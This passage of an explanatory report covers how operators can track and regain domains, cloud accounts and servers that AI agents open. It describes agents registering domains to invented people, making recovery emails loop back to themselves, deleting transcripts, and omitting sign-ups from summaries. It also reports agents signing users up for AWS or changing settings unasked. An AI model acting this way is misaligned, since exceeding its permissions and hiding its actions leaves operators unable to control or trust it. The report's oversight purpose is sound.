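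The operator has no such power over the second account itself. An AWS organization's list of accounts includes only its own members, and Google Cloud and Azure limit their lists of projects and subscriptions in the same way. An agent that signs up with a Gmail address gets a Google Cloud project with no organization above it, and one that uses a personal Microsoft login gets a separate tenant. An AWS organization's policies also don't cover a program that rents a server through another host's website, because the program makes no requests to AWS.

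## Domain names and the accounts that depend on them

An agent needs an email address to sign up for services outside its operator's organization, and if it has its own domain name, it can create any number of addresses. Whoever controls a domain name such as example.com decides where visitors to the website go and which mail server receives messages for every address ending in that name. They can therefore receive password resets for any account that uses one of those addresses.

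A domain name is also one of the longest prepaid purchases an agent can make. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the nonprofit that coordinates the domain name system, limits the unexpired term of a registration to ten years. If a domain cost $12 a year and the seller offered an eight-year term, an agent under Stripe's default limit of $100 a month could pay for all eight years at once.

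### Registrant, account holder and payer

Customers buy domain names from ICANN-accredited companies called registrars, or from the registrars' resellers. For instance, Cloudflare sells the names that agents buy through Stripe's tool. The registrar enters each name in the database of a registry, which manages all the names with one ending, such as .com.

The registrant is the person or entity on record as the holder of the domain name. Someone else may have the login to the registrar account, and a third party may pay. ICANN's *2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement*, which every accredited registrar signs, defines an "Account Holder" as anyone who pays for a name or otherwise controls its management without being the registrant. This definition is awkward for agents, because the operator may have paid while the agent has the login. Being the account holder does not itself give anyone a right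 to the name.

The registrant has to be "a person or legal entity", so an agent cannot be one. A registrant has rights that an account holder lacks, such as the right to approve or refuse a move to another registrar. But the login matters more from day to day, because anyone who has it can usually change the name servers, which hold the addresses of the domain's website and mail servers. A registrant without the login has to ask the registrar for help.

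ICANN's agreement with registrars creates no obligations to outsiders, including registrants, so a registrant whose registrar ignores the rules has to rely on its own contract with the registrar or complain to ICANN. The agreement covers generic endings such as .com and .org, while country endings such as .nl have their own rules.

### How registrars check contact details

A registrar has 15 days after a registration to check the registrant's details. It has to confirm that the email address, phone number and postal address are in the right format and, where feasible, that the street exists in the city. It then sends either the email address or the phone a code, which the registrant has to return. If the registrant doesn't respond, the registrar must verify the details manually or suspend the name. The registrar must also check manually if a separate account holder doesn't respond, but it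 doesn't have to suspend anything.

An agent with a mailbox can return an emailed code. If it also enters a real street address, an invented name could pass all of these checks.

The European Union's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law, requires member states to make registries, registrars, resellers and privacy services keep accurate and complete registration data and have procedures for verifying it. The directive's *Article 28, Database of domain name registration data* (2022) also requires these companies to answer requests for access to the data within 72 hours. An operator trying to find out who holds a name could make such a request, but it would have to show a lawful reason and might be refused.

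The strength of the check depends on the country. *Uniform implementation of NIS2 article 28 remains a long way off*, from the Dutch registry SIDN, points out that the article doesn't specify who must verify the data, which data they must verify or how. The Danish registry, Punktum dk, has chosen a demanding version. According to its *Implementation of NIS2*, identity verification covers the registrant's name, address, phone number and email address, and takes place at registration, whenever the details change and after a well-documented report that they are wrong. This would make it much harder for an agent to register a Danish name to someone who doesn't exist.

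### Privacy and proxy services

Many registrars offer a privacy or proxy service to keep a customer's details out of the public directory. With a privacy service, the customer is still the registrant, but the directory shows the service's contact details. With a proxy service, the provider becomes the registrant and licenses the name to the customer.

An agent that ticks the proxy option at checkout gives the registrant's rights to the proxy provider, even if it entered its operator's details correctly. The operator then depends on the provider's terms, which must explain when the provider will reveal a customer's identity. If the registrar or an affiliate runs the service, the registrar must also keep the customer's name and contact details, so it can at least check the operator's claim.

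ICANN plans to accredit privacy and proxy services but had not yet drafted the policy in February (ICANN, 2026). The public directory often leaves out personal data even for names registered without such a service, so an operator that looks up a name its agent bought may learn only the registrar, the dates and whether the name is locked.

### How a name moves to another registrar

A registrant who is unhappy with a registrar, or locked out of the account there, can take the name elsewhere. Under ICANN's *Transfer Policy* (2024), a transfer works like this:

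1. The registrant asks the current registrar to unlock the name and provide its authorization code, which is unique to that name.
2. The registrant gives the code to the new registrar, which sends a transfer request to the registry.
3. The registry checks the code and notifies both registrars.
4. The current registrar notifies the registrant within 24 hours. If the registrar doesn't object within five days, the transfer goes ahead.

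The current registrar cannot withhold the transfer code solely because of a payment dispute. It has five days to provide the code and unlock the name, unless it lets registrants do both themselves. Many registrars offer these options in the customer's account. If the agent holds the login, the registrar might argue that offering them is enough, and the operator would have to reply that it cannot get into the account.

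The new registrar is also supposed to get the registrant's express approval, but ICANN suspended enforcement of that requirement in January 2020. An agent with the account login could therefore probably get the code and move the name, because the transfer goes ahead unless the registrant sees the notice and objects.

Some registrars also used to take transfer approval from the administrative contact, a second person on the record. Realtime Register's *ICANN Updates gTLD Transfer Policy from 4 August 2026* announced that the registrar would take approval from the registrant instead. At registrars that have made this change, an agent can no longer approve a transfer just because its address is in the administrative field.

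Transfer locks delay both thieves and rightful owners. The current registrar may refuse a transfer for 60 days after registration or an earlier transfer. It must refuse for 60 days after a change of registrant, unless the registrant opted out of that lock beforehand. Changing only the registrant's email address counts as a change of registrant. An operator that wants to correct the registrant record and change registrars can avoid the mandatory lock by transferring the name first.

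ICANN's *Transfer Policy Review Final Report* recommends replacing the optional 60-day block on transfers after a domain is registered with a mandatory 30-day block. ICANN's council for generic names approved the report in March 2025, but the change was not among the projects ICANN was implementing in February 2026.

### When the operator holds the name and the account

In the invented example, the agent paid $12 for a domain name, and the operator cancelled the card three hours later. Suppose first that the agent registered the name to the operator, in the operator's existing registrar account.

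The operator then has full revocable control. It can log in, remove the agent's access and point the name wherever it likes. It should check the name servers as well as the individual settings, because the agent may have moved the settings to its own account at another company. Changing the name servers at the registrar overrides those settings, although some computers will keep using the old ones until their saved copies expire. The operator should also lock the name and replace the authorization code in case the agent has copied it.

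### When the agent holds the account

If the agent entered the operator as registrant but opened the registrar account with its own mailbox, the operator's position depends on which email address the agent gave for the registrant.

If the agent gave the operator's address, the operator receives the registrar's messages about the name. It can object if the agent tries to transfer the name away, and it can refuse to be replaced as registrant, because the registrar must get confirmation from both the old registrant and the new one. The operator can also ask for the transfer code and move the name to another registrar, which adds a year to the registration. But the name was registered only three hours ago, so the current registrar may refuse the transfer for 60 days. During that time the agent can still log in and change where the website and mail go, unless the registrar agrees to lock the account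 or move the name to another.

If the agent also gave its own mailbox as the registrant's email address, the operator's name is on the record but every code and notice goes to the agent. The operator would have to prove its identity some other way, perhaps with company documents. It should contact the registrar early, because a registrar may refuse a transfer if there is a reasonable dispute over the registrant's identity. A refusal would at least keep the domain name where it is while the registrar considers the evidence.

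If the agent has already transferred the domain name to another registrar, the old registrar can call an emergency contact at the new one, which has to respond within four hours. The registry reverses the transfer if both registrars agree that it broke the rules. Only registrars, registries and ICANN can use this channel, so the operator has to persuade the old registrar to make the call.

The operator is also responsible for the domain name in the meantime. ICANN's list of registrants' responsibilities includes "sole responsibility for the registration and use" of the name, and a registrar will hold the operator responsible if the agent's website is harmful.

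### When the registrant doesn't exist

In the worst case, the agent registers the domain name to an invented person and uses its own mailbox at every step. The operator has then paid $12 but has neither the login nor the registrant's rights.

The operator can report the false details. A registrar must take reasonable steps to investigate a report from anyone, and it can suspend or cancel the name if the details are deliberately inaccurate. If the registrant doesn't answer the registrar's questions within 15 days, the registrar must suspend, block or terminate the registration until it has validated the details. But an agent that reads its mail could reply with more plausible details. The *2024 Global Amendments to the 2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2024), also from ICANN, require registrars to act promptly on solid evidence of abuse such as phishing, so the operator can also report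 the agent if it is using the name that way.

Disputing the card payment might also work. If the bank takes the $12 back, the registrar may refuse to transfer the name elsewhere, but only after putting it on hold, which stops the website and mail from working. The dispute would also weaken the operator's claim to the name.

All of these routes are more likely to get the name switched off than handed over, and the registrar decides. The operator would probably need a court order or a sympathetic registrar to get the name itself. Its best evidence is the payment. Registrars must keep records of how a customer paid, and logs that can include the customer's IP address, for at least 180 days, so an operator should make its claim within six months.

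### When proof of ownership leads back to the agent

A problem with the $12 domain name can also block access to the agent's other purchases. Suppose the agent registers example.net to an invented person, then uses admin@example.net for the registrar account and hosting@example.net for the account with the $1,200 server.

The operator asks the hosting company for access, and the company offers to send a reset link to the address on file, hosting@example.net. The operator then asks the registrar for control of example.net, and the registrar offers to send a code to admin@example.net. Both procedures are sensible, but both messages would go to the agent.

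Other common tests of ownership fail in the same way. A provider may ask a customer to prove that it owns a domain by adding a line of text to the domain's DNS settings, which the agent can do and the operator cannot. Even domain capture, which lets a company take over accounts registered under its email domain, would help the agent, because the agent controls the domain.

An agent could create this circular dependency without intending to escape. For example, if its operator asks it to keep a project separate from the company's mail, registering a new domain with its own addresses is a tidy way to do that.

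An operator that has lost control of its domain needs evidence that doesn't depend on the domain, such as card records or a court order. It should usually go to the registrar first. If the registrar gives it control of the domain, the operator can direct the domain's email to its own server and request password resets for every account that uses an email address there. Some of those accounts may still require a second login step that the agent controls.

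Getting the name suspended is quicker, but it also stops mail to the domain, so neither the agent nor the operator can reset the agent's passwords. The server keeps running at its IP address, and the agent may still be logged in.

The circular dependency can also end when the registration expires. If nobody renews the name, the registry eventually releases it, and the next registrant can receive mail sent to the old addresses. An operator could try to buy the name at that point, but a stranger might register it first and take over any remaining accounts.

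### Keeping recovery addresses out of the agent's reach

Every account an agent opens should have a recovery address on a domain the agent cannot administer. If the hosting account had used an address at the operator's own domain, the operator could have reset the password within minutes, whatever happened to example.net.

The agent can still receive the verification codes it needs if the operator forwards copies of messages to it or lets it read one mailbox. An agent with that access could change an account's password, but the operator could reset it unless the agent had also replaced the recovery address.

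The agent should not have access to the registrar account, the domain's settings or the admin account for the domain's mail service. Operators can easily overlook an agent's access to the settings. An agent that publishes the company's website may have a key for editing them, and the same key may let it redirect the company's mail. A separate domain used only for account recovery avoids this risk and costs about $12 a year.

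The registrar account for that domain needs a recovery address on a different domain. Otherwise, if the domain lapsed or the registrar suspended it, the operator could not receive the email needed to get back into the account. The operator might also pay for the domain several years ahead, because if it lapsed, its next owner could use it to get into every account that depends on it.

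## What identity checks establish

Hosting companies and registrars could settle ownership disputes more easily if they had verified the customer's identity when the account opened. In an identity check, also called a "know your customer" (KYC) check, a provider collects and verifies information about who the customer is. Providers verify little in most cloud sign-ups. Even a thorough check can show only that some person is linked to an account, not that this person runs the agent or holds the owner login.

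### What a cloud sign-up checks

Besides the payment method and phone code, AWS's ordinary sign-up form asks new customers to choose a personal or business account and verify their billing address. Sometimes it adds a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Customers in India may face another check. AWS usually activates the account within minutes but can take up to 24 hours, and it may email the customer for more information. None of the listed steps requires a business customer to prove that the company exists or that the person signing up works there.

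Some providers also ask for an identity document, such as a passport.

| Check | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Emailed code | Whoever is signing up can read the mailbox | Whether a person or a program reads it |
| Phone code | Whoever is signing up can receive a message or call at that number | Who has the phone, and who will have it next year |
| Card authorization | The card works and its issuer will approve the amount | Whether the cardholder agreed to this purchase |
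| CAPTCHA | Someone or something solved the puzzle | Who that was, and for whom they solved it |
| Identity document | The document looks genuine and, if the check includes a live photo, its holder probably took part | Who will use the account and who has the password |

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* evaluation, published in April 2025, found that AI models struggled to pass identity checks. Models have since become far more capable.

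The payment card is often the best lead to a real person, because a bank has usually identified the cardholder. American banks must also collect information on the people who own or control their business customers. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) proposed changes to this requirement in November, including how often banks must collect the information, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). But a hosting company doesn't see the bank's file. It learns only that the issuer approved a charge, and tracing that charge leads to the payer, who may not own the account.

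### A customer who passes every check

In another invented case, a furniture shop wants an agent to run its website and hires a freelance developer, Maya, to set it up. The hosting company asks for a passport. The shop's director is traveling, so Maya opens the account with her own passport, phone and card, and the shop pays her back. The agent will handle the hosting company's notices, so she enters the agent's mailbox as the login address. The agent then rents a server for 12 months at $1,200.

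Everything Maya entered is true, so a stricter document check would find nothing wrong. But the shop is the operator, Maya is the customer of record and the payer, and whoever controls the agent's mailbox can reset the password. Six months later, Maya works elsewhere and the shop wants to stop the agent. The hosting company's records list Maya rather than the shop, and she can't log in if the agent has changed the password.

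The check still has some value. The hosting company can phone Maya, who can explain whose website it is. Her passport also gives her a much better chance than the shop of convincing support staff. If the director had completed the check, the shop would have that advantage. People who have shown a passport also have reason to care what happens in their account.

A provider could connect the check to the login. For example, it could have Maya register a security key (a small device that confirms a login) during the passport check and require that key for any change to the password or recovery address. The provider would then know that Maya held the owner login that day. But she might give the key to someone else a week later, and she still wouldn't be the operator.

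Companies can be stand-ins too. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the company Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips at a data center in Johor, Malaysia, on behalf of the Chinese company Alibaba. If the report is right, a check on Speedmatrix alone could have confirmed that it was a real company without revealing who was using the chips.

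Malaysia is advising its data centers not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on an American blacklist, including Singapore-based Megaspeed (CNA, *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, 2026). A data center can easily compare the list with the names on its contracts, but this won't catch a listed company that has someone else sign.

### The American proposal of 2024

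In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have required cloud providers to find out who is behind the name on the contract. The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) applies to companies that sell "infrastructure as a service", meaning computing power, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. It explicitly covers free trials and virtual private servers, the kind of server an agent is most likely to rent. It probably wouldn't cover a domain name or an ordinary software subscription.

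Each provider would have to run a written customer identification program. It would work roughly like this:

1. The provider finds out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are "U.S. persons". These include citizens, permanent residents, companies organized under American law and anyone located in the United States.
2. If they all are, the remaining requirements don't apply to the account.
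3. If not, the provider collects names, addresses, the places where the customer will use the service, payment details, an email address, a phone number and the internet addresses used to access the account.
4. The provider verifies the customer's and beneficial owners' identities before it opens the account, using documents, other methods or both.
5. If it can't form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who they are, it follows its own written procedures for refusing, restricting or closing the account.

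A beneficial owner is an individual who either "exercises substantial control over a customer" or owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. This test is useful when the customer is a company whose owners and managers are not publicly known. If a holding company rents 1,000 servers, the provider would have to ask who its beneficial owners are.

But the definition of a beneficial owner concerns control of the customer, and an operator needs control of the account. In the furniture shop's case, the customer is Maya. The 25 percent ownership test can't apply to a person, and a client that hires her for one job hardly has substantial control over her. If she had signed up through a company she owned, the provider would have recorded her as its beneficial owner and would still have had no record of the shop. The agent couldn't be listed either, because the draft requires a beneficial owner to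 be a natural person.

If the shop itself had been the customer, the test might well have identified its director. The provider would then know who was behind the shop, but the password resets could still go to the agent's mailbox.

One requirement concerns the account itself. For foreign customers, the provider would have to record the internet address, date and time of each login and administrative action, as part of continuing to verify the person's "ownership or control" of the account. If a freelancer's account was being run around the clock from a data center, the provider might want to ask why, but many honest customers who automate their work would show the same pattern.

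The records might not help the shop much. A provider would have to keep them for at least two years after the account was closed or last accessed, but could not share them with third parties unless the law allowed it. The shop isn't the customer, so the provider might treat it as a third party.

Commerce took comments on the draft until April 29, 2024, and never finalized it. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

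### The rule in force since November 2026

A newer rule does require some data centers to investigate their customers, but only for a particular purpose. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of sensitive technology. Since 2009 it had treated selling computing power over the internet as outside its export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. A company that couldn't import advanced American chips could therefore rent time on them in a third country.

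The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, narrows this gap. A company now needs a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they will go into a data center that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to certain customers. Those customers, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. To comply, data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters must investigate their customers closely enough to learn whether anyone in those places owns or controls them, even through other companies.

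Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant volume as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how much calculation a chip can do. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, rates about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Data centers that share work over a network count together toward the threshold.

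The rule therefore leaves out nearly everyone an ordinary agent deals with:

- Customers with no ownership or control links to Macau or an embargoed country are outside the rule, and a data center only has to establish that they have none.
- Servers without advanced AI chips are not covered, and those are the servers that run most websites.
- Computing power below the threshold needs no license, though a data center with many Chinese customers may have to ask small ones about their owners to know its total.
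- Online shops and social media companies can use the chips for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show their users, without triggering the license requirement.
- Data centers in the United States are not the target, because the new control applies to chips going to data centers overseas.

A host that rents the furniture shop a $1,200 server would have no reason under this rule to learn that the shop exists.

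For the customers it does cover, the rule deals with stand-ins better than the 2024 draft would have. It applies to computing power supplied "to or for" a covered company, whether access is direct or indirect. If a data center knows its customer is running chips for a Chinese company, it can't rely on the customer's name alone. The rule also covers later changes of use, according to Morrison Foerster, so checking a customer once at sign-up isn't enough. Data centers that were already supplying such companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. The bureau is taking comments until January 19.

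An earlier chip export rule, published in the Federal Register on January 15, 2026, has a similar aim. It allows certain chips to be exported to China if, among other conditions, the recipient uses "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorized remote use. Both rules address who benefits from the computing power, and neither was designed to establish who can change an account's password.

### The Cloud Security Act

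American cloud companies may get duties of their own under the U.S. Congress' *Cloud Security Act* (2026), which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June 2026. The bill addresses the same workaround. *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, points out that China doesn't need to own a restricted chip if it can rent one from an American provider.

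Public descriptions of the bill don't make clear how much it would require. The Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026) says it would give providers tools to flag suspicious behavior and report misuse, which suggests voluntary reporting. But Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) describes mandatory KYC rules for providers, and quotes Moolenaar as saying the legislation "will require" them to verify their users' identities. A draft prepared for the U.S. Congress (2026), dated January 11, would have had the Commerce Department require providers to verify foreign customers. The text may have changed between January and June.

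In either form, the bill is about foreign entities that use American data centers to train AI models. It would be of little help to an operator whose agent has rented a web server.

### Credentials that name a company

Other proposals would identify the agent or link it to a person or company. Most rely on digital signatures. A signer uses a secret key to produce a code that anyone can check with a matching public key, so the recipient can tell which key signed a message and whether anyone has altered it since.

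For companies, the most developed system comes from the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which oversees a worldwide register of 20-character codes for companies and other organizations. The verifiable version of the code, the vLEI, is a chain of signed credentials. GLEIF authorizes issuers, which check a company and then sign a credential for it. Further credentials name people who hold roles at the company, such as finance director.

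A provider that receives a message signed with a role credential learns that the company exists and that the signer holds a particular role there, such as finance director. If the finance director also signs a statement naming the company's agent, the provider can trace the agent to the company. This would fill a gap in AWS's sign-up form, which lets anyone select "Business" and type in a company's name.

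### "Know your agent"

Payment companies have adapted "know your customer" (KYC) checks into "know your agent" checks. Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. The agent signs its messages to an online shop, and the shop checks the signature against a key that Visa lists. The shop learns that the agent comes from a company Visa has approved, and may also receive details that help it recognize the customer. Skyfire, a payments startup, signs a token that can name the agent, the platform it runs on and the person or business behind it. In both schemes the seller relies on someone else's checks, much as Cloudflare relies on Stripe's when an agent opens an account through Stripe Projects.

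Cloudflare's Hashed User ID deliberately provides less information. When many people use the same agent service, such as Meta's Muse, a website can identify only the service, not the individual users. If one of them abuses the site, the site may have to block them all. A hash turns an account name into a fixed string of characters that doesn't reveal the name. Rijo (2026) explains in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that a site can use this hash to act against one account without affecting the service's other users.

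A provider can use the hash to recognize the same user on a second visit, but would have to ask the agent service who that user is. A hash isn't a signature, so it doesn't verify anyone's identity. The furniture shop couldn't use the hash by itself to prove that an account belonged to the shop.

Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) also announced a coalition to develop open standards for agents that act for someone else. Rijo reports that the work will go to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, and that Cloudflare hasn't named the coalition's members. The paper deals mainly with agents that run on a company's servers. Many coding agents run on their operators' own computers, which is a separate problem.

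### Research on agent IDs and delegation

*IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and making information about the instance available to anyone who deals with it. The ID could lead to the system's safety certifications or its history of incidents. The company that deploys the system would be the natural one to issue the ID, and an outside body could sign the certifications.

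IDs for AI agents have been proposed partly because people may not know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. A hosting company that received an ID with the agent's order could at least find out which company deployed the agent. Whether it also learned the operator's name would depend on what the deployer attached to the ID.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, by Tobin South and colleagues in 2025, comes closest to recording the operator. It extends OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, and uses three tokens:

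- an ID token for the user, which the user's login service signs;
- a token that identifies the agent and describes it;
- a delegation token, in which the user authorizes that agent and sets limits, and which the user signs.

The furniture shop's director might sign a delegation token allowing the agent to rent one server for up to $100 a month. The hosting company would learn who authorized the agent, which agent it was and what it was allowed to buy. The company could then refuse to charge $1,200 upfront for a full year.

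### Whether credentials would have helped the shop

If the hosting company had required a delegation token from the shop's director, its records would have connected the account to the operator from the first day, and the shop wouldn't have needed Maya's passport. Such a token is an exception to the claim that identity checks can't identify the operator, but only if the operator signs it. If Maya had signed because the director was away, the token would have named her.

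A signature also proves only that someone or something used the key. If the key is on a computer the agent controls, the agent may be able to sign its own authorization. South and colleagues' design therefore depends on the operator keeping the signing key, or the login that unlocks it, away from the agent.

None of these credentials determines who holds the owner login. A hosting company could accept a valid delegation from the shop and still send password resets to the agent's mailbox. To give the shop control, the company would have to save the credential and let whoever signed it take over the account later. If the director withdraws the delegation, the agent might be unable to open new accounts, but the prepaid server would keep running unless the hosting company noticed the withdrawal and acted on it.

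### Privacy

Stricter checks mean more companies hold copies of passports, and any of them could leak those copies. The login records that Commerce wanted would also show when and where a person works. The draft tried to limit the danger by restricting which employees could see the records and suggesting encryption. Collecting less data would be safer. A role credential can show that someone may sign for a company without giving the hosting company a copy of a passport, and a hashed ID can help block an abuser without revealing anyone's name.

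The same protection can work against an operator. If a hosting company knows an account only by a hash, it can't tell the furniture shop that the account belongs to the shop's agent. As a compromise, the agent service could keep the real name and release it only when the operator asks or a court orders it. This limits how many companies hold the name, but the operator then depends on the agent service's records.

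Some people have good reasons to rent a server without giving a name, such as journalists working under a hostile government. Others have no passport. A provider could serve both groups by asking for documents only when a customer pays for a long term or a large amount of computing power. The 2024 draft allowed for some of this by letting providers match their procedures to their size, their products and the risks. Under such a policy, a journalist could pay month by month without showing a passport. An agent could do the same, but it would lose the server soon after it ran out of money.

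### Cost

No American ally had announced a similar requirement when Commerce published its draft, and Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) reported concern that American providers could lose business to foreign ones. The draft would have covered foreign resellers of American cloud services, but not foreign companies with their own data centers. That objection is stronger now because an agent can find sellers that rent out servers for cryptocurrency without asking for a name.

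The case for identity checks is stronger if customers won't move to an obscure host to avoid showing a passport. Most businesses probably won't, because they need a large provider's services. This is less true of someone who wants to hide, and an agent told to find the cheapest server may choose one regardless of who sells it.

The cost of an identity check matters most for small purchases. Suppose verifying a document costs the provider $2. That is negligible for a $1,200 server, but it is a sixth of the price of a $12 domain name and more than VpsAgent charges for an hour on its smallest server. The Commerce Department's draft would have let companies that only resell an American provider's services adopt that provider's identification program instead of designing their own.

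Checks also slow agents down. An agent that has to wait for its operator to photograph a passport loses much of the benefit of signing up by itself. With a reusable credential, the operator would complete one check and the agent could present the result to many providers. All of those providers would then depend on that check, and if a stand-in had completed it, every account opened with the credential would be in the wrong name.

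## Finding and recovering an account an agent opened

An operator cannot shut down an account it doesn't know about, and a provider cannot warn an operator whose name it never learned. The operator therefore has to search for the accounts first, then convince each provider that the operator should control them.

### Following the money

A card statement shows the date, amount and seller for each payment. If the agent has its own virtual card, the statement is close to a list of companies to contact. But a prepaid purchase appears only once per term. If the agent paid for a year of server rental in June, an operator that searches in November and checks only the last three months will miss it, so the operator should read every statement since the agent got the card.

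Free accounts, such as those on AWS's free plan, don't appear at all.

A single card charge can also cover several purchases. Haranas reports that agents can now buy some products on AWS Marketplace and add the cost to the customer's existing AWS bill. The card statement then shows one payment to AWS, perhaps slightly higher than usual, so someone has to open the itemized bill to see what the agent bought.

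Requests for approval used to alert people to new purchases, but companies can now let agents buy some software without them. On AWS Marketplace, a company can give an agent a budget for certain products and choose which purchases need a person's approval (Shao, 2026, *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*). Matt Yanchyshyn, who runs the marketplace, thinks that an agent that needs a login service for a website it is building, for example, should be able to start a free trial, and perhaps pay for a month, without asking. Each trial could leave behind an account at another vendor.

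If the agent pays in stablecoins, a public ledger shows when it paid, how much and to which wallet address. The address doesn't include the seller's name, but the amount sometimes helps identify the seller. For instance, a payment of $359.99 matches the price of VpsAgent's most expensive one-year server.

### Mail, logins and network traffic

Most sign-ups produce at least one email. If a company doesn't know which address it used for an AWS account, AWS advises searching for messages from @signin.aws and @verify.signin.aws. The search should cover every company mailbox that someone might have used. For other providers, the same method works with phrases such as "verify your email" or "your invoice".

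An agent that can read a mailbox may also be able to delete messages from it. The mail server's delivery log is harder for the agent to change, and it usually shows who sent a message and when, even if the message has been deleted. Neither a mailbox search nor a log search covers a mailbox outside the company.

Many companies use single sign-on, which lets employees log in to many services with one company login. The login system records each service they log in to. If an agent chose "Sign in with Google" while using a company Google account, the record should show which service it signed in to and when. The record won't show accounts that have their own passwords, or accounts that an employee opened with a personal Google login.

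Network logs list the internet addresses that company computers have contacted, so a first visit to a hosting company that nobody at the firm uses is worth investigating. But the traffic is normally encrypted, so the log won't show whether the agent bought a server or only read the price list. If the company already uses AWS, a second AWS account will hardly stand out. An agent that runs on a rented server doesn't appear in the company's network logs.

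### The agent's own logs

Many agents save a transcript of the commands they run and the replies they get. This transcript is usually the best source of information about an account, because it may contain the email address, account number and plan, and sometimes the password. An operator should copy it before wiping the agent's computer.

The transcript can still be incomplete. If the agent wrote a script that opens accounts overnight, the transcript may contain the script but no record of what the script did when it ran. An agent that can edit its own files can delete the transcript. The summary an agent writes for its operator may also leave out a sign-up that the agent treated as a minor step.

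Separate software can keep a second record of what agents do. In September, Solo.io, which sells software for managing AI agents, released a free tool called agentdesktop. It lists the AI programs on each company computer and can record their activity if administrators turn that on. Each program's requests carry a label, such as the name of a coding agent, but Solo.io's *Introducing agentdesktop* acknowledges that another program on the same computer could ask for the same label. The records can therefore link a request to an employee's computer without proving which program made it.

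RedMonk's *Inside the AWS Agent Toolkit with Liam Greenamyre* (2026) describes AWS "context keys", labels attached to requests that distinguish an agent's actions from a person's in accounts the operator already knows about. These labels may not help if the agent uses a person's login. *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials* (Smith, 2026) describes an engineer who was already signed in to AWS on a work laptop, and whose agent used the engineer's credentials to get details about the company's AWS setup.

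### The case of Christian Posta

*An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services* (Smith, 2026) is the best-known report of an agent signing up for cloud services unasked. According to Smith, Christian Posta, a senior executive at Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his machine. The agent fixed it but also signed him up for AWS services, and Posta wasn't sure what else it had touched.

Smith doesn't report which services these were, what they cost or which email address the agent used. It isn't clear whether the agent opened a new AWS account or added services to one Posta already had. This matters because Posta could have switched off services in his own account but might have had no login to a new one.

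The story also comes through a company with a product to promote. Smith's article is about agentdesktop, which Solo.io says it built because of the experiences of Posta and two colleagues. The company's launch announcement, *Solo.io Extends Agentic Governance to the Desktop with agentdesktop* (2026), doesn't mention Posta. The incident is still plausible, since agents can now do everything it involved.

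In another story, the husband of Solo.io's chief executive asked Claude to repair something on his computer. Claude also changed other settings, and he didn't find out for days. If someone this close to the industry can lose track of what an agent did on his own computer, the furniture shop from the previous section will probably have more trouble keeping track.

### Control of the recovery mailbox

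Once an operator has found an account, the fastest way to prove ownership is to show control of the recovery mailbox, because the provider's software checks this without an employee reviewing the claim.

To recover an AWS account, the operator enters the root user's email address, opens the reset link sent there and chooses a new password. This should take a few minutes. If someone has deleted the mailbox but the operator owns its domain, AWS suggests restoring the address or setting up a catch-all, which collects mail sent to addresses that no longer exist.

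The new password may not be enough. AWS requires every root user to set up multi-factor authentication (MFA), a second login step, within 35 days of first trying to sign in to its web console. If an agent opened an account two months ago and has been using the console, it has probably set up an MFA device. AWS's *Recover an MFA protected identity in IAM* explains how to get past a lost one:

1. The operator enters the root email address and password, and chooses to troubleshoot the device.
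2. AWS sends an email to the root address, and the operator follows its instructions.
3. AWS calls the account's primary contact number, and the operator types in a six-digit code from the AWS website.
4. The operator signs in, removes the old device and adds a new one.

This also takes minutes if the operator has both the mailbox and the phone. If the agent gave a phone number that the operator can't answer, the operator can change it from another login with administrator rights. Without such a login, the operator has to ask AWS Support.

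Recovering an account can be slow. In *URGENT*, a post on AWS's question-and-answer site, a customer says they controlled the root mailbox and reset the password but got stuck at the MFA step because a former developer had the device and wasn't responding. The customer's only other login could view bills but couldn't change security settings. By then the company's website had been down for more than ten days.

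If the agent's MFA app runs on the agent's computer, an operator could easily destroy the MFA device by wiping that computer. The operator should look for MFA apps and backup codes before wiping it.

None of this is necessary if the account belongs to the operator's AWS organization, because the organization's administrators have other ways to access it. AWS can also consent to the transfer of a customer's contract to someone else, but this probably won't help a locked-out operator, because the existing customer would normally have to agree.

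### Control of the email domain

Some providers let the operator prove control of the email domain instead of the mailbox, by adding a line of text to the domain's DNS settings. This works even if nobody can open the original mailbox, but not if only the agent administers the domain.

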